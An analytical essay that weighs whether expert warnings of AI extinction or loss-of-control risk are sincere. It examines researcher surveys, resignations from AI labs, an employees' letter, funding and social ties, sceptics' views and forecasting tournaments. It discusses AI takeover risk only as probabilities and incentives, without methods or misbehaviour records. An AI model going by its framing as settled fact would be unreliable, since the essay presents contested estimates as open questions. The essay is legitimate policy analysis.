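The low response rate matters more, because worried researchers may have been keener to reply. If only 20 per cent of those who did not reply would have given an estimate of 10 per cent or more, the true share among everyone invited would be about 23 per cent, less than half the published 51 per cent. The number of worried researchers would still be large, since 51 per cent of 1,489 is about 760 people, all of whom had published at leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups responded at similar rates in the 2023 round. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, though it doesn't show how worried those who did not reply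 were.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to how the 2023 round framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the round used four different questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the median answer was 5 per cent on three of them and 10 per cent on the other. The exact wording therefore made little difference, but all four questions drew attention to an extreme outcome. Portfolio reports that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. A researcher could think extinction has a 10 per cent chance of happening and still name a more immediate problem first, but most people who believed the risk was that high would probably mention it.

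AI Impacts isn't neutral either, since its blog has a post called "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". Cybernews, a technology news site, also found concern when it asked 103 researchers in early October 2026 whether a self-improving AI system could become a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent found this very plausible, 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible and 7.8 per cent not at all plausible. That poll was small, and it followed a month of alarming headlines. The AI Impacts answers date from long before the attack on Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation, so neither event can have influenced them.

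#### Agreement on what, exactly?

The researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them put it at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. (Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, sponsored his post.) But about three-quarters of the respondents gave at least 1 per cent, which most people would consider far too high a risk of losing human control. They agree that the danger deserves attention, much as the signatories of the 2023 statement did.

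The respondents don't agree on what to do about the risk. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. So 63 per cent did not want a slowdown, while 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent risk. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent held both views. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people profess fear to get regulation.

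#### Company researchers and academics

Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, and says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders. The survey does show that worry is common among people who don't run or work for a leading developer, but its headline figures combine industry and academic researchers, so they can't show whether one group worries more. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled.

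A fair comparison of the two groups would need a sample of company staff large enough to analyse separately, with similar seniority and specialisms on both sides. Even then, the academics would not be fully disinterested. Many AI professors consult for companies, and doctoral students may hope to join one. Their field also gets more students and grants when people think AI is important. These interests are weaker than Altman's, but they could all bias academics' views in the same direction.

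### Three people who left

#### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in May 2023, when he was 75. He had worked there for ten years, since Google bought his small company for $44 million. He gave up a salary, but he was already wealthy and old enough to retire, so his departure was not a very costly signal. But it did remove an interest, because as long as Google paid him, listeners could suspect that he was protecting or promoting its business.

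Since then he has become one of the most quoted scientists in the world. His 2024 Nobel Prize was for much earlier work on neural networks, not for his warnings. Philip Ball would point out that it is also somewhat vain to believe one's invention might end the world, but Hinton could have enjoyed his fame more comfortably by talking about medicine.

His expertise doesn't make his 10 per cent estimate reliable. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

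#### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo took a much larger financial risk when he left OpenAI without promising not to criticise it, since that could have cost him about $2 million in shares. He did not lose the money, because OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares after the press reported that it asked departing employees for such promises. His decision is still almost as strong evidence of his sincerity, because he made it before he knew how it would turn out.

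He has since gained a good deal. He founded a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, and its 2025 scenario "AI 2027" made him famous. But in 2024, when he was an unknown researcher, fame was less certain than the $2 million. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, now cites him as evidence that the warnings are sincere. Alexander may well be right about him, but readers shouldn't treat the two men's views as independent.

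#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, though the exact sum is uncertain. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when an employee interested mainly in money had an unusually good reason to stay. It is also uncertain what he will do next. He has received worldwide attention, and a nonprofit that shares his views might hire him, but another leading developer probably wouldn't.

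Prospect calls him a junior researcher and is surprised by the stir his posts caused. His rank is a good reason not to defer to him about whether AI will kill everyone. But he was in a good position to check his other claim, that executives choose words that "sound sensible" in public and that he hears the same people express fear in private. Like Reginald Harris, who knew about the cocaine first-hand, he can report what his colleagues told him without a theory of superintelligence.

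If Coxon is right about this, the warnings are sincere but milder than what the speakers believe. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that he also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of playing down the power of what they are building. A company that saw danger as its best advertisement would do the opposite. But his account is one man's recollection of private conversations, and he had just accused his former employers of recklessness.

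The three departures are stronger evidence about the people who left than about the danger. Journalists report a resignation when the employee says that AI might kill everyone. An unknown number of engineers think their colleagues' fears are silly, but they have no reason to resign over it, and journalists would have little reason to report it if they did.

### Employees who stayed

Far more employees have warned without leaving. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI work, among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026. Amodei also signed. The signatories ask only for the means to slow down later, not for a pause or slower work on today's models.

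Each employee risked very little by signing. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares in his company, and a law that slowed the industry by a year would cut their value by 9 per cent. He would lose $180,000 if the law passed. But if his signature raised the law's chance of passing by only one in 100,000, his expected loss would be $1.80. Employees also ran little risk of annoying their managers when their chief executive or chief scientist had signed too. By the same arithmetic, they had almost nothing to gain, so they most likely signed because they agreed with the letter.

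The signatures from Meta and Nvidia are more interesting because both companies joined the industry letter that month warning legislators against heavy regulation, so employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were departing from their employers' public position. Zhao's signature made signing somewhat safer for the Meta staff. The 1,171 signatories are a small fraction of these companies' employees, and there is no way to tell how many of the others disagreed, how many were afraid to sign and how many never saw the letter.

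Some employees go much further than the letter. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is his own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from current models low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI as reportedly estimating 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

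Averaging such figures would be a mistake. Nanda gave his in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, had published 12 of its 22 interviews, and admitted that safety teams were over-represented. One of the 12 is with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee who runs Palisade. In another, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

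She is right to raise it, but her salary could bias her in either direction. A safety researcher needs the danger to be real enough to justify her job, but manageable enough that she doesn't have to ask whether she should be there at all. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. So the job may attract people who give estimates like 10 per cent, which make the work seem both urgent and worth doing.

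#### Beliefs inside one company

Colleagues also influence one another. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

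The staff may know more, since they use the models all day and see new ones first. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, or have persuaded one another to expect it. The survey covered AI's future capabilities, not extinction, but people who expect little progress rarely fear a loss of control. Whatever the causes, a second warning from inside Anthropic adds much less evidence than the first.

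### The people who reassure

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every AI developer and would lose orders if they slowed down. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Andreessen, the start-up investor, wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error. Their reassurances are weak evidence, because both men would probably have offered them whether or not AI was dangerous.

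Like Altman, Zuckerberg and LeCun can point to how early they stated their views. Zuckerberg called people who spread doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" in a Facebook broadcast in 2017, years before Meta released a chatbot. But Facebook already relied on AI to choose what its users saw, so he had a business to protect.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed the extinction scenario. He worked for Meta from 2013 and now runs an AI company of his own that Alexander values at $3 billion. LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, and his company is developing a different kind of AI. Investors who believe him have a reason to worry less about his rivals' models and to put their money into his company. His technical argument may still be correct, and it is old enough that he can't have invented it for the new company.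 Anyone who treats Altman's early statements as evidence of sincerity has to treat LeCun's the same way.

Bender and Narayanan are harder to dismiss as self-interested. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) with Sayash Kapoor. The essay argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will be able to keep control of it.

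Sceptical academics do have something to lose. They compete for grants, readers and invitations, and a sceptic stands out in a field full of excitement. Someone who has published a book called *AI Snake Oil* would be embarrassed to announce that AI might end civilisation, just as Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be embarrassed to discover that superhuman AI could be built with few deaths. Both sides have much the same interest in not changing their minds.

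Not all of the academic critics offer a lower estimate of the danger. Prospect says the real argument against the warnings is about framing rather than probabilities, and quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that regulating a "future fantasy" would distract from governing present technology. A person could agree with Stilgoe about priorities and still put the danger at 5 per cent in a survey. Narayanan's argument does bear on the probability, because if AI spreads slowly, people will have time to notice and correct its failures. That makes it the better starting point for anyone looking for disinterested evidence against the danger.

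Academics also disagree in smaller polls. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Some called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to say, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The highest answers, between 60 and 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who may well have discussed the subject with each other.

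### Money, books and jobs in common

People who warn about AI often know one another, and many share sources of money. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It has supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and AI Impacts, and in 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million. The foundation disclosed that its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

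Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, links the campaigners to the companies even more directly. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in its 2023 letter, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An investor can sincerely want both a careful developer and a slower industry, but his support for both can't count as two independent opinions.

Funding explains some of the warnings better than others. A nonprofit whose donors fear extinction probably won't announce that the danger has passed, and donors choose people who already agree with them. But Yudkowsky was warning long before much funding was available, and Hinton didn't need a grant. Bengio turned to the subject in 2023 and founded LawZero, a nonprofit for safer AI, in 2025 with money from Tallinn and other donors who fear extinction. The grants came after the fear, so they can't have caused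 it, though they could make it harder to give up.

Careers also connect the groups. Christiano worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI before leaving in 2021 to found a research nonprofit. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He no longer works for a developer, which removes one interest, but he and Amodei have tested their ideas on each other for about a decade.

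Many of them also read the same books. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out how a machine with a badly chosen goal might destroy humanity. Musk recommended it that year, and Altman did so in one of his 2015 posts. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, spread the argument and persuaded many young people to make AI safety their career. If someone got the idea from Bostrom, as did their colleagues and the donors who pay their salary, their warning adds only a little to the evidence Bostrom gave.

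One experiment shows that a shared source can produce agreement without any shared interest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models have no financial stake in the answer, yet their typical estimate matched the median of the human researchers in the latest survey. They were trained on human writing, so their answers mostly reflect the human debate.

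Hinton is the clearest case of someone who reached this view by another route. He knew the old arguments and for decades thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. He changed his mind in early 2023, partly because of what the newest language models could do and partly because identical copies of a digital model can share whatever each learns, which human brains cannot do. He based his conclusion, which may be wrong, on the technology he had helped to invent.

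### Which explanations survive

The idea that developers invented the danger to sell their products can't explain why so many others agree with them, including about 760 researchers who gained nothing from their answers, employees who risked or gave up fortunes, and campaigners who want to close the companies. A sales motive could still explain why a particular executive warns as often or as loudly as he does.

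Regulatory capture is no better an explanation of the wider agreement. Most of those 760 researchers own no company that a licence would protect, and some wanted AI to develop faster. A desire for attention could explain a television interview or a viral post on either side of the argument, but not a survey answer that is reported only as part of an average.

Shared sources are much harder to rule out, because they can affect people whose incentives have nothing in common. Most AI researchers had surely heard the extinction argument by December 2024. If it contains a mistake that experts find hard to see, thousands of them could sincerely repeat it. The best evidence that they aren't simply repeating the argument is that their answers range from 0 to 100 per cent, and that the median doubled between 2023 and 2024 although the argument was the same. The median may have risen because models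 improved, but researchers may also have influenced one another.

People in a profession can also share an inflated idea of its importance. Everyone in the AI Impacts survey chose a career in AI, and people who thought AI would never matter much mostly chose other careers. Comparing AI researchers in companies with those in universities can't remove this bias, because both groups have it.

Professional forecasters with no special attachment to AI offer a partial check on these warnings. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median estimate among superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate about world events, was 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as high.

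This fits the suspicion that specialists exaggerate. But the superforecasters, who had the smaller stake in AI, underestimated its progress more. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Both forecasts were far too low, as AI reached that standard in July 2025. Neither group has yet shown that it can forecast what AI will do to people.
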